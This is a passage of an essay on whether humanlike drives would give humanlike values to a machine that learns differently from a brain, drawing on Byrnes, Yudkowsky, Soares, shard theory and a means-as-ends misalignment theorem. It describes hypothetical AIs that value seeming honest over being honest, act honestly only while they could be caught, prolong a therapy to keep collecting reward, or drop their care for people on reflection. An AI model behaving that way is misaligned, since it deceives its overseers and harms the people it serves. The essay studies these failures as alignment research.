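# Would humanlike drives produce humanlike values in a machine that does not learn like a brain?

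## The question and the concepts it needs

People care about many things for their own sake, such as their friends, fairness, comfort, and the good opinion of others. One account traces these values to innate drives, a brain that learns, and the life in which it learns. This account matters for artificial intelligence because engineers build learning systems and choose what to reward. If human values come mostly from the drives, copying the drives into a machine might reproduce a good part of the values. But if human values depend heavily on how brains learn, the same drives could produce different values in a machine that learns differently.

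A small child and an artificial agent could spend a year with the child's aunt, each receiving reward when she smiles. Either could come to care about any of four things: the aunt's happiness, the look of her smiles, being praised (with the smile as a sign of praise), or the reward itself, with the aunt and her smiles as ways of getting it. As long as she smiles only when she is happy and pleased with the learner, all four produce the same behavior. Unusual situations would reveal the differences. If the learner could do the aunt a favor that she would never hear about, a learner that cares about her happiness would do it, but one that cares about praise would have no reason to. A learner that cares about the look of smiles would have a reason to seek out photographs of her smiling, and one that cares about the reward itself would have a reason to press a switch that triggers it directly.

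The example goes back to 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed superintelligent machines that would learn from human expressions of happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine of that power would recognize human faces, voices and body language better than people do, and that no molecular picture would fool it. They disagreed mostly about what the machine would count as a smile. Even if it detected smiles perfectly, the four possibilities above would remain open, because they concern what the machine learns from the reward.

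### Drive, reward, estimated value, values

A *drive* is an innate mechanism that produces reward or aversion in certain conditions. Hunger is the standard example. Tomova (2021) describes a theory that loneliness signals an unmet need and produces a drive to seek company, as hunger produces a drive to seek food. The rival view is that loneliness is just unpleasant. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reserves the term "drive" for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he guesses that humans have dozens of them and warns that they are hard to describe in everyday words because they respond to things like hormones. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he is quite sure that humans have a "drive to feel liked / admired". In an artificial agent, the counterpart of a drive is code that somebody wrote.

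*Reward* is the positive or negative signal that a drive sends, and it changes what the learner does or wants. *Defining Social Reward*, a systematic review of human and animal studies, counts a smile or a compliment as a reward. Byrnes, however, uses the word only for the signal in the brain, so he does not call cheese a reward, though eating it triggers rewards in a hungry mouse. His usage is safer for this question because a smile that a child doesn't notice triggers no signal. Reward is also not itself a goal, and whether the learner comes to want it is one of the things to find out.

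The phrase "the same reward" simplifies the aunt example, because her smile at the child would usually trigger two rewards that Byrnes distinguishes. Sympathy Reward comes when a friend seems happy, and Approval Reward comes when a friend seems to like or admire you. An engineer's smile detector may have only one output.

*Estimated value* is the learner's prediction of how much reward will follow from a state or a thought. Reinforcement learning researchers call the predictor a value function, and Byrnes also calls it a "learned critic" in *The technical alignment problem*. The prediction and the reward can disagree. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would produce plenty of reward, but the person's estimate of the value of taking it is low, and the person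 acts on that estimate. Some people go further and tamper with the reward, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

*Values*, in the plural, are what an agent comes to care about for its own sake, as its choices in new situations show. Something can have a high estimated value without being one of the agent's values. The sight of the aunt's car may have a high estimate because it predicts smiles, but the child loses interest in the car on hearing that she has sold it. A child who cares about the aunt's happiness would still care about it after hearing that it will bring no more reward. Byrnes's nearest term is "desire", a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. He adds that a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, but this is a claim about brains, which keep learning. In a network whose training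 has ended, the desire would not fade.

### How the learners work

In *reinforcement learning*, a learner acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a good score. Hibbard stressed in *Reply to AIRisk* that reinforcement learning is a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one algorithm. Two reinforcement learners both learn from a score but can differ in nearly everything else.

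In an *actor-critic* system, one component, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, learns to estimate the value of situations. If the aunt smiles when the critic had predicted nothing, the surprise adjusts both components. The critic raises its estimate for similar situations, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Some dopamine cells in the brain behave much like this surprise signal, as described in an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine *Asterisk*.

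A *model-based* learner also has a world model, its internal knowledge of how things are and what follows from what, so it can predict a plan's outcome before acting (for example, "If I hide her keys, she will be upset"). The critic scores the predicted outcome. Byrnes concludes that the reward function evaluates a plan only after the learner has carried it out, which matters a good deal for values. Until then, the learner has only the critic's score to go on, and that score is an extrapolation if the plan is unlike anything in the learner's past.

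*Backpropagation* is the usual way to train an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. The method measures the error at the output and works backward through the layers, calculating how a small change to each connection would have altered the error. It then adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces the error. Byrnes thinks biological neurons cannot do exactly this, though he notes many proposals for something equivalent. A reader who knows neuroscience replied under his post that some recent proposals are persuasive. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists other differences raised by critics of the comparison between brains and artificial networks. Real neurons communicate in spikes, a visual signal has time to cross only a few synapses before the animal must act, and feedback connections dominate the cortex, whereas deep networks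 often pass signals forward through dozens of layers.

A *transformer* is the network design behind current language models. It processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, and at each layer every position draws information from other positions. How much it draws from each depends on what the network has learned. *Pretraining* means training such a network to predict large amounts of data, usually human text, before giving it any reward. Byrnes finds pretraining stranger than people realize, because when the network learns that people write a certain word next, it acquires a tendency to write that word itself. A person who sees somebody queue for ice cream learns a fact about queues, but joins only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. So a pretrained model could write tenderly about aunts before it had received any reward for a smile, a head start the child does not have.

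### Byrnes's two subsystems

Treating drives and the learner as separate ingredients assumes that they can be separated, and Byrnes has made the most explicit case that they can be in humans. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts begun in 2022 and revised in January 2026, he sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that they start with no useful learned content, as a randomly initialized network does. The third post, *Two subsystems*, calls the regions that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and it builds the world model and the plans. The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds innate reactions and drives, and it sends the signals that train everything else.

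In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, with about 80 percent in the cortex and striatum together and about 10 percent in the cerebellum. His estimate was 96 percent until July 2024, when he stopped counting the thalamus and the pallidum. He holds that the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning are all innate, so learning from scratch does not mean starting from a blank slate.

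The division would explain why humans and squirrels turn out so different despite having vaguely similar learning machinery. In Byrnes's admittedly oversimplified version, the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He also holds that every human motive, including compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. One of his arguments, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), uses the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If its reward were set to zero everywhere, it would emit random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

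All of this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he is unsure how mainstream it is. In its favor, he cites research finding little cortical control of movement in newborns. He also points to the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, whose fine wiring seems to be random, so whatever receives their output has to learn how to use it. The *Asterisk* essay adds a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the hypothesis would put most of the species-specific design. The essay still calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

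Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex contains evolved modules, would probably reject the picture, as would those who think that evolution "pretrained" the cortex. The reader who defended brain-like versions of backpropagation made the related point that animals that have never seen anything already have visual cortex cells that prefer lines of a particular orientation. That result does not settle the matter, because Byrnes allows that some learning happens before birth. A preference for oriented lines is also very different from a social preference, such as one for honest friends. But the dispute bears on the main question because, if evolution put human content into the cortex, an engineer who copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave out part of human nature.

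Byrnes worries about *brain-like AGI*, a future general AI that would use the brain's main learning principles with whatever drives its programmers choose. He expects them to choose badly. The most recent statement of his view, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), addresses how innate social drives could become linked to the learned concepts they need. This report considers the reverse case, in which somebody gets the drives right but puts them into a machine that does not learn like a brain.

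### Values as a function, and the test nobody can run

One can write the dependence as

values = f(drives, learner, experience)

where the learner comprises the architecture, the learning rule, the world model and *credit assignment*, the process that decides which earlier states, actions or connections change when reward arrives. The question is then how far the output moves when only the middle term changes. It probably has no answer of the form "40 percent", since the effect of changing the learner may be large for some drives and negligible for others.

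The things these terms describe also affect one another. A learner's actions influence what it experiences later. For example, a child who finds smiles delightful spends more time near people who smile. Drives can also depend on learning. Byrnes notes that a person can receive a reward just by thinking, for instance on realizing that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment. The same circuit would not produce that reward in a learner that never had the thought.

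With those cautions, the ideal test would connect the same set of humanlike drives to a human cortex in one case and to, say, a transformer in the other. The two would need equal ability, because otherwise a difference in competence might be mistaken for a difference in values. Both would have the same body and spend the same years with the same aunt. They would then face the secret favor, the photographs and the switch.

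Nobody can replace a child's cortex, and it would be wrong to do so. Nobody can write down the human drives either, because the part of the brain's reward function behind kindness and norm-following is still unknown, according to Byrnes, who works on this problem. Matching the experience would be nearly as hard, because people would treat the two learners differently. Nature mostly provides the reverse comparison, in which the learner stays roughly the same and the drives differ. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who understand ethics well enough to answer quiz questions about it but are not moved by it. If he is right about the cause, such people show that drives matter a great deal, but they are little help in judging how much the learner matters.

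The available evidence therefore approximates the test in pieces.

| Kind of evidence | Part of the test it approximates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Reasons why a change of learner should or should not matter | The size of the effect |
| Brain research | Real drives at work on a real brain | A second kind of learner |
| Conditioning experiments on animals | Control over rewards and over much of the experience | Usually, again, a second learner |
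| Comparisons between species | Different brains with overlapping drives | Matching drives, bodies and lives |
| Simulations | The whole design in miniature: same reward, same world, different learner | Anything as rich as a human drive or a childhood |
| Training experiments on language models | The same reward for different networks, or at different stages of training | Humanlike drives, and a start free of human text |
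| Observation of deployed systems | Choices in varied situations that no experimenter planned | Control over nearly everything |

### Three different claims

Human drives would almost certainly not give a machine human values if that means identical values, with the same concerns in the same proportions. Even two siblings with the same kind of brain and much the same upbringing do not have identical values.

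A weaker claim is that the machine's values would be similar enough to human values to be recognizably humane. The machine would care about people's welfare as an end in itself, even when that was inconvenient, about as reliably as a decent person does. "Humane" here means more than "within the human range", since that range includes sociopaths.

Another claim is that someone who knew the drives could predict the values. This can be true even if the humane claim is false. For example, an engineer might know that her agent will come to care only about the look of smiles. It can also be false when the humane claim is true, because decent values might emerge in a way that nobody could have predicted from the drives. Even in humans, knowing the drives isn't always enough. Addictive drugs would rank very high in a catalog of human rewards, but the catalog alone would not show that many people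 refuse to take them. The more one must know about the learner, in addition to the drives, to predict its values correctly, the more the learner contributes to them.

The three claims also call for different evidence. One pair of learners that diverge is enough to refute the claim of identity. The best test of humane values is whether the agent is kind when it has to give something up and gets no praise. A prediction counts only if it was made before training began, and an explanation afterward of why the agent loves photographs is much weaker evidence.

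## Theory: why the learner might shape the values

The argument that the learner matters has four steps.

1. A learner receives reward only in the circumstances that it happens to meet.
2. Many different sets of values fit the rewards it received there.
3. The learner's own biases select among those sets.
4. A learner with different biases may therefore select different values.

The child and the agent who spent a year with the aunt are in this position, with four candidate values still possible. Philosophers would say that the rewards *underdetermine* the values.

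The limit on circumstances is real, but it loosens for a learner that never stops learning, because whether each new situation brings a reward can rule out some candidate values. The values we would most like to keep may be ruled out first. A child who secretly does the aunt several favors and gets nothing for them might gradually lose interest in doing them. Some situations are also hard to rehearse. For example, somebody would have to give a machine power over everyone before they could reward it for behaving well with that power.

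*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example of different values fitting the same evidence. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream. The assistant is inferring someone else's goals, whereas the child is forming her own, but in both cases the evidence fits more than one goal. The example doesn't show how many of the possible goals differ in ways that anyone would care about. "The aunt's happiness" and "the aunt's happiness except on leap days" both fit the child's year of rewards, but the difference hardly matters.

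Since the rewards do not settle the choice, something else must, which could be the learner's architecture, its learning rule, the order of its experiences, or chance in the starting strengths of its connections. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a good example of a bias in the learner. An AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who likes honesty. Hugh can approve only of what looks honest to him, so his approval fits both a desire to be honest and a desire to come across as honest. Byrnes expects the AI to learn the second desire, because how the AI comes across affects how Hugh reacts, so a learner that predicts what happens next has an immediate use for that concept.

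This is a guess, and it also shows the weakness of the last step. Byrnes's reason applies to any learner that predicts people's reactions, and a transformer can do that as well as a cortex can. The two could differ in nearly every detail and still both prefer looking honest. So the argument shows that changing the learner could change the values, but not that it would change them enough to matter. For that, the two learners' biases would have to favor different candidates, people would have to care about the difference, and the difference would have to show up in what the learners do.

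### The lever and the machinery

An early version of the argument concerned upbringing. Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) is named after a television story he had heard secondhand, in which a captain takes the control lever from a captured alien ship that can dematerialize, and his own ship can then dematerialize too. The captain's mistake is to take the lever without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they propose to give an AI kind parents and expect a kind AI. Parenting, like the lever, is easy to see, and it varies from family to family. The machinery inside the child that responds to parenting is hidden and much the same in everyone, so people forget it is there.

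Yudkowsky supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from the sensor to the coat. Someone who saw only the cold and then the coat might think the cold alone produced the coat. Becoming kind in response to kind parents is also a conditional response, so it should be harder to build than unconditional kindness. A conditional response also doesn't have to copy its input. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of partial languages speak a creole with a full grammar, and Soviet indoctrination failed to raise selfless workers. Yudkowsky concludes that a programmer who cannot write kindness in directly certainly cannot write the machinery that turns good parenting into kindness.

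This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that experience alone is enough. It is less decisive about a machine with human drives, because the essay does not separate the drives from the rest of the machinery. Copying the drives would copy all the machinery only if the cortex holds no evolved social content, which is disputed, and perhaps not even then. A drive may produce kindness only when it acts on a learner that represents other people in a suitable way. If so, a drive copied without that kind of learner would itself be a detached lever.

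The essay's example of a word with no machinery behind it is dated. It was a program that stored only a few lines about apples, such as "apple is-a fruit", whereas a model pretrained on human text has learned far more about them. But that difference is in knowledge, and Yudkowsky's point about upbringing concerns what a learner comes to care about.

### Soares on the details of niceness

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made a more general case in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He was answering people who hoped that training an AI among other agents and rewarding it for playing nicely would tend to make it really kind. He gave four reasons for doubt, some of which apply more than others to a machine that already has human drives.

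One reason is that evolution need not have produced kindness. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors form alliances, but other traits could have served the same purpose, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others find easy to read. Byrnes replied in a comment that he agreed that rerunning evolution would be dangerous, but that the views Soares was attacking did not involve rerunning it. This reason mostly does not apply to a machine whose makers copy the human drives.

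Soares's point about detail is stronger. Even if a mind solves the problem of trust by adopting some of other people's aims, it still matters how many it adopts, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, how it guards against fakers, and where tolerance turns into friendship. A mind that differs from ours in all these respects might not be nice in any sense people would recognize. Some of these details probably belong to the drives, so copying the drives would copy them too. Others, such as how long a grudge lasts, could depend on how the learner remembers.

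The reason most directly about the learner is that it may determine which useful means become valued as ends. People start cooperating because it benefits them, and some come to value cooperation for itself. Soares thinks this happens through a specific human mechanism, and that an AI would turn different means into ends. He suspects that empathy also relies on a quirk of human architecture. In the aunt's house, both learners find that carrying the shopping to the kitchen makes her smile. The child might come to value helping her, while the agent might come to value carrying things to kitchens. Soares writes that an AI "is liable to respond to similar training incentives in very different ways", even if the incentives were the same as ours.

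Soares's remaining reason is reflection. An intelligent agent will notice conflicts among its motives and try to resolve them, and its resulting motives may depend on how it does this. Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it cannot see or discard it. He also describes a person who greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about it. On reflection, the person may side with the doubt, even though the pleasure was much stronger. If so, two agents that behave almost alike today could end up with very different motives, and knowing which motives are stronger now would not be enough to predict the outcome. Soares concedes that his examples are implausible and rests his case on the general pattern.

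### Is the outcome really so sensitive?

One commenter objected that whether the details matter "hinges on the sensitivity argument", which Soares had not given and which the commenter described as an argument about basins. A *basin* is a range of starting points from which a process ends in about the same place, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley reaches the same river. If humane values have a wide basin, a machine could get many details wrong and still arrive at them. Another commenter called Soares's points "not strong enough to be wrong" and asked for experiments.

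One reader of the argument about reflection asked what criterion the agent would use to choose among the consistent sets of values it could adopt. If its final values are changing, it is doing more than removing inefficiencies, and Soares does not say what guides the change. Another reader had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory, a research program on how values form through learning within a lifetime. He or she suggested that an agent that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would foresee that some ways of resolving its conflicts would destroy its altruism, and would avoid them. The reader granted that it is probably hard to connect a value to reflection securely enough for that to happen.

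The objection about sensitivity is right about Soares's post, which lists many ways the outcome could vary but does not show that it varies much. But the objectors did not show that a wide range of conditions would lead to similar outcomes either.

A real argument for high sensitivity would look something like the theorem that Marklund and colleagues proved for a tiny artificial world. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move on to a goal worth a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state and waits again. The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average reward per step of

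ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, that is about 0.97. Now suppose the agent pursues a slightly wrong reward r̂, which mixes the true reward r with V\*, the long-run value of each state under the best policy:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

Here β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent confuses means with ends, and c and k only rescale the numbers. By the theorem, for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent will stay in the intermediate state forever if M is large enough and ε small enough. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. The agent stays because the wrong reward gives the intermediate state some value for being on the way to the goal. It can collect that value at every step, whereas reaching the goal sends it back to a long wait. In the numerical example, a value of 5 is enough, since staying then earns 5 per step by the wrong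 reward, against about 1.03 for moving on.

The disaster occurs in this world because the most rewarding state is hard to revisit, while an unrewarding state that leads to it is easy to occupy. The proof covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in richer environments with the same features. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist values small signs of progress. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist might keep prompting those signs and never finish the treatment. The aunt's happiness is different because she can be happy again tomorrow. Some confusions are harmless. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others in which the learner's reward for each action is how far that action falls short of the best one available. This leaves the best policy unchanged if the figures are exact, but agents did poorly in tests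 when the figures were only approximate.

The theorem concerns a reward that is wrong from the start, while a machine with faithfully copied drives would have the right one. But a learner that came to value the wrong means as an end would behave like a machine given the wrong reward, so the theorem still shows that a small error of the kind Soares describes can be disastrous. It also shows that the amount of damage depends on facts about the environment, and neither Soares nor his critics had established those facts for human values.

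How hard the agent optimizes also matters. Soares, writing as So8res, criticized a proposal to train an AI around diamonds in the hope that it would come to care about them. He expected the AI to value various correlates of the training objective, so the universe it liked best would probably be full of something other than diamond. An AI that only preferred to have a few more of those other things would do much less harm.

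### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* summarizes the case. They argue that minds can use other means to meet the challenges that humans meet through curiosity, and that human kindness came from the details of our biology and ancestry. They also argue that evolution works very differently from gradient descent, which trains artificial networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their connections, and that an AI that began with some kindness might lose it as it reflected and changed itself.

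The new part of *Human Values Are Contingent* is mostly the role it gives to culture. The paper argues that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, played a real part in ending most slavery. It expresses the hope that humanity could have reached the same conclusion by another route, but finds little sign of this in the historical record. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each historical event, so its history would have drifted further and further from ours. The paper therefore concludes that nobody can just raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen.

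The history doesn't give enough support for that conclusion. The drift they describe happens when a species has to build its culture from scratch. A machine that grew up in the aunt's house would, like the child, meet a culture that already condemns slavery. It might absorb that culture badly, but that would depend on how it learns. Compounding would become a serious worry if many such machines later developed a culture of their own.

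They also mention that people's values differ widely, which they regard as a bad sign for anyone who wants repeatable results. This is weak evidence about the learner, since all people have roughly the same learning system. They also think a large majority of people would press a button to stop all life on Earth from dying, and that much agreement is close to what the humane claim requires.

The supplement is tentative in places. Its authors would be "saddened, not shocked" to find that only 1 percent of alien species cared about creatures unlike themselves. They think universal kindness is much more likely in an alien society than it is to appear spontaneously in an AI trained to solve synthetic problems and predict human text. But such an AI differs from a person in drives, learner and experience, so even if they are right, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from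 the learner. The supplement adds contingencies to the 2022 list without measuring any of them.

### Byrnes: adapt the drives, do not copy them

Byrnes shares much of this pessimism but draws a different practical lesson. In his comment under *Niceness is unnatural*, he called building the niceness-related human drives into an AGI exactly as they are in people "almost definitely a very bad plan". For all he knew, the drives work only with a human body and a childhood at human speed in a human family. He still thought them worth understanding, and was spending 80 percent of his effort on that at the time, because engineers who knew how the drives work could tailor them or find a different design with a similar result. He hoped for a science that could use an AGI's drives and training environment to predict what it would grow up to want. He did not include the learner among those inputs because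 he assumes a brain-like one.

In his introductory series, he contrasts two possible arguments for trusting an AGI with humanlike social drives. The "easy & reliable" argument begins with the premise that "Our AGI is inside the human distribution in every respect", so whatever people have observed about humans would also hold for the machine. The "hard & fraught" argument begins with an attempt "to understand exactly how innate social instincts combine with life experience", but he leaves the explanation blank, to be filled in by a textbook that nobody has written. Without that textbook, a designer could not work out which drives and experiences would produce which values.

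He thinks the easy argument will not be available. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists may reconstruct only part of the circuitry, perhaps the 20 percent that accounts for 80 percent of human social behavior. The machine could simulate ten times as many neurons as a brain has. It might also run a thousand times faster, so that 20 years of experience took a week, and real-time family life would slow its training enormously. Adapting the drives would weaken the easy argument further, since every deliberate improvement moves the machine further from the human cases the argument relies on. A transformer with human drives would be further away still, and the unwritten textbook would need a part on how values depend on the learner.

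By 2026, Byrnes had become more specific about what to adapt. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* repeats the warning against "slavishly copying" human instincts. He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. He then asks how the two drives he keeps could go wrong in a brain-like machine. The machine might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. It might behave honestly only while it risked getting caught, and a powerful enough machine would face no such risk. Byrnes argues both the optimist's and the pessimist's side, and ends up thinking that some motives, such as pride in being honest, can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that "it's not automatic".

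The notes also contain a loose argument about how sensitive the outcome is to the strength of Sympathy Reward. If it were very strong, the machine would want to maximize bliss, even if that meant strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. If it were very weak, it would do nothing. The optimist reasons that there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overriding every other motive. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but neither knows where the range lies or how wide it is, and a different learner might need a different setting.

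Byrnes suspects that an innate dislike of confusion, combined with Approval Reward, can grow into a lasting pride in finding the truth and sharing it, and he thinks this happened to him. He used to explain part of the process by people's mistaken, implicit assumption that others share their preferences. A very intelligent machine would soon correct that mistake, and the pride might disappear with it. He now leans toward an explanation based on a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which would be more likely to last, but he is still quite uncertain. If he is right, this form of honesty depends on a quirk in how brains handle thoughts, which no list of human drives would include. An engineer who gave both drives to a transformer would have no particular reason to expect the same quirk.

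## Theory: why different learners might reach similar values

Yudkowsky and Soares looked for places where a machine might diverge from a brain. People who expect less divergence usually point to something that brains and artificial networks share, and argue that values come mostly from it. In shard theory, this is reinforcement. Beren Millidge, who studied both neuroscience and machine learning, emphasizes language and culture. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes the demands that any capable learner faces. Millidge has also argued that a certain kind of learner develops empathy automatically, a claim specific enough to check with arithmetic.

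### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts, starts from a limit on what genes can do. The genome can build a circuit that responds to sugar, because the nerves from the tongue run to much the same place in everyone. It cannot easily build one that responds to the thought of a friend, or of death, because the cortex learns those concepts and may store them in a different place in each brain. Researchers face a similar problem when they search a trained artificial network for its concept of a tree. So the innate reward circuits have to be crude, and the cortex starts out mostly blank.

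Reinforcement then builds motives on top of the crude rewards. Suppose a baby happens to get some juice in its mouth, and the taste triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just before, including those that recognized the juice pouch and moved the arm. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* recounts a version in which the baby later learns to move around looking for the pouch and to work out where it might be. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of computations a *shard*, meaning an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

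Social motives are supposed to form in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After a year with the aunt, a child might have one shard for making her laugh, another for earning praise and another for helping in the kitchen. Each shard makes the child favor plans that would achieve its goal according to the child's world model, and the child's behavior is a compromise among the shards.

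Under shard theory, a learner in the aunt example may well acquire several of the four candidate values at once, because each was active before some of the rewards. A machine with a different learning system might then care to some degree about the aunt's happiness, even if it also cared about smiles for their own sake.

### Reward as a cause of values

Turner's best-known claim is the title of one of the posts, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward changes how a learner thinks, but it does not follow that the learner wants reward. One of the simplest reinforcement learning methods shows why. After each action, the method changes the network's connection strengths θ by

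Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in the connections that would most increase the logarithm of that probability. The reward R and the step size α only determine how far to go in that direction, or in the opposite direction if R is negative. Nothing in the formula requires the network to have any idea of R, let alone to prefer more of it.

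So a child who has never pressed the switch that triggers reward directly has no reinforced habit of pressing it. The child could still come to want reward itself, for example by often thinking about reward just before receiving it. That desire is one possible result of learning, but the definition of a reinforcement learner doesn't require it.

The argument is strongest for learners that adjust their tendencies directly, as in the formula. A model-based learner that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is closer to having reward as its target, because its designers built the search that way. One commenter under *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* accepted the theory for very basic reinforcement learners but wondered whether larger ones that run for longer would develop higher-level goals. Turner's point therefore removes one reason to expect every reinforcement learner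 to end up pressing the switch, but it doesn't establish what a particular learner will want instead.

### From brains to artificial networks

Interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. These similarities are substantial. Like a brain, a deep reinforcement learner is a large network that starts with random connections, and rewards strengthen the computations that preceded them. Many such learners also train on prediction, as the cortex probably does.

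The conclusion that different learners would reach similar values also requires the premise that their remaining differences have little effect on which computations a reward strengthens. There is reason to doubt this premise because, according to shard theory, values form during credit assignment, the step that determines what gets strengthened. One shard theorist illustrates credit assignment in the brain with a rule that strengthens everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. Backpropagation instead calculates a separate adjustment for each connection. If an aunt smiles at a child's joke, the first rule might strengthen the child's idle thoughts about the aunt's mood, while backpropagation might leave them unchanged because they made no difference to the joke.

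Defenders of the theory argue that the burden of proof is on skeptics. They say that reinforcement of this kind is the only process known to have produced human values, so anyone who says it will fail in machines should name a difference between people and machines that explains why it worked in people. One defender granted that the learner's biases might be such a difference. The demand is reasonable, but it does not show that the known differences are harmless.

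The account of brains is disputed too. One reader pointed out that twin studies find political attitudes to be partly heritable, so the genome must influence even quite abstract values. The reply was that mathematical skill is also heritable, although nobody thinks evolution built algebra into the cortex, and that genes might act by setting how fast a region learns or how it is first wired. If so, part of the genome's influence on values acts through the learning system, and an engineer who copied only the reward circuits would lose it. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* also criticizes the theory for neglecting top-down influences on learning, which may make the brain's values less local than a collection of shards would be.

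Byrnes agrees that model-based reinforcement learning tends to create a mess of conflicting desires. Like Soares, he worries that a machine making its desires consistent might discard its concern for people, much as a person tries to get rid of a taste for junk food. He says he is uncertain about the outcome. He has also questioned whether the simplicity of human drives is as reassuring as some people find it, since simple drives are of little use to an engineer who does not know what they are. One reader replied that simple drives should at least be easier to find by experiment.

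### Values from language and culture

Millidge gives the drives an even smaller role. In his account, which he calls speculative, human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns by predicting what people say and do. A child learns "fairness" the same way it learns "chair", because the concept helps with those predictions. Parents and friends reward fair behavior, so the child's learned reward predictor comes to predict high reward for fairness. It also predicts higher reward for concepts that the cortex represents similarly. Millidge thinks this is why people who favor one of a party's policies often warm to its others, even when the policies are logically unrelated.

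He expects culture to have the most influence when basic needs are met. A comfortable person gets few of the strong signals that frequently guide a hungry person, and so relies on a prediction of what somebody in their position ought to do.

If this is right, a network that learns to predict human text should acquire similar value concepts, and larger networks should acquire better ones. Copying hunger or the desire for revenge would be unnecessary, and perhaps counterproductive, since people's drives often conflict with the values they profess. Developers would still have to attach reward to the right concepts and keep it attached under pressure. Millidge considers attaching it the most uncertain step. Training by reward might use moral concepts the network already has, or it might build something new alongside them.

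Byrnes objects that knowing a culture's values is different from being moved by them, and gives the example of sociopaths who can pass an ethics quiz. He answered this kind of view most fully in a discussion with Matthew Barnett, who had argued that people learn that hurting others rarely pays and then turn this into a moral principle. Byrnes replied that plenty of useful habits never become moral principles. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, for example, but nobody feels guilty about leaving one out when the book is too fragile for it. He thinks people care about norms because of an innate drive to do what impresses those they admire, and that the norms could be almost anything, including hopping backward on one foot.

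This reply is more encouraging for a machine with copied drives than it first seems. If a drive for approval makes learners retain their culture, a machine with that drive could acquire human culture by living among people. It would still face the problem of Hugh, whose approval is equally consistent with being honest and with only appearing honest.

Some readers think Byrnes draws the line between prediction and desire too sharply. One cited reports from police psychology of officers who become so fixated on expecting a shooting that they fire after the suspect has surrendered. If people sometimes do things just because they predict them, humans and language models are a little more alike than Byrnes allows. But a few such cases under extreme stress do not show that ordinary kindness works this way.

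### Do all capable learners need similar drives?

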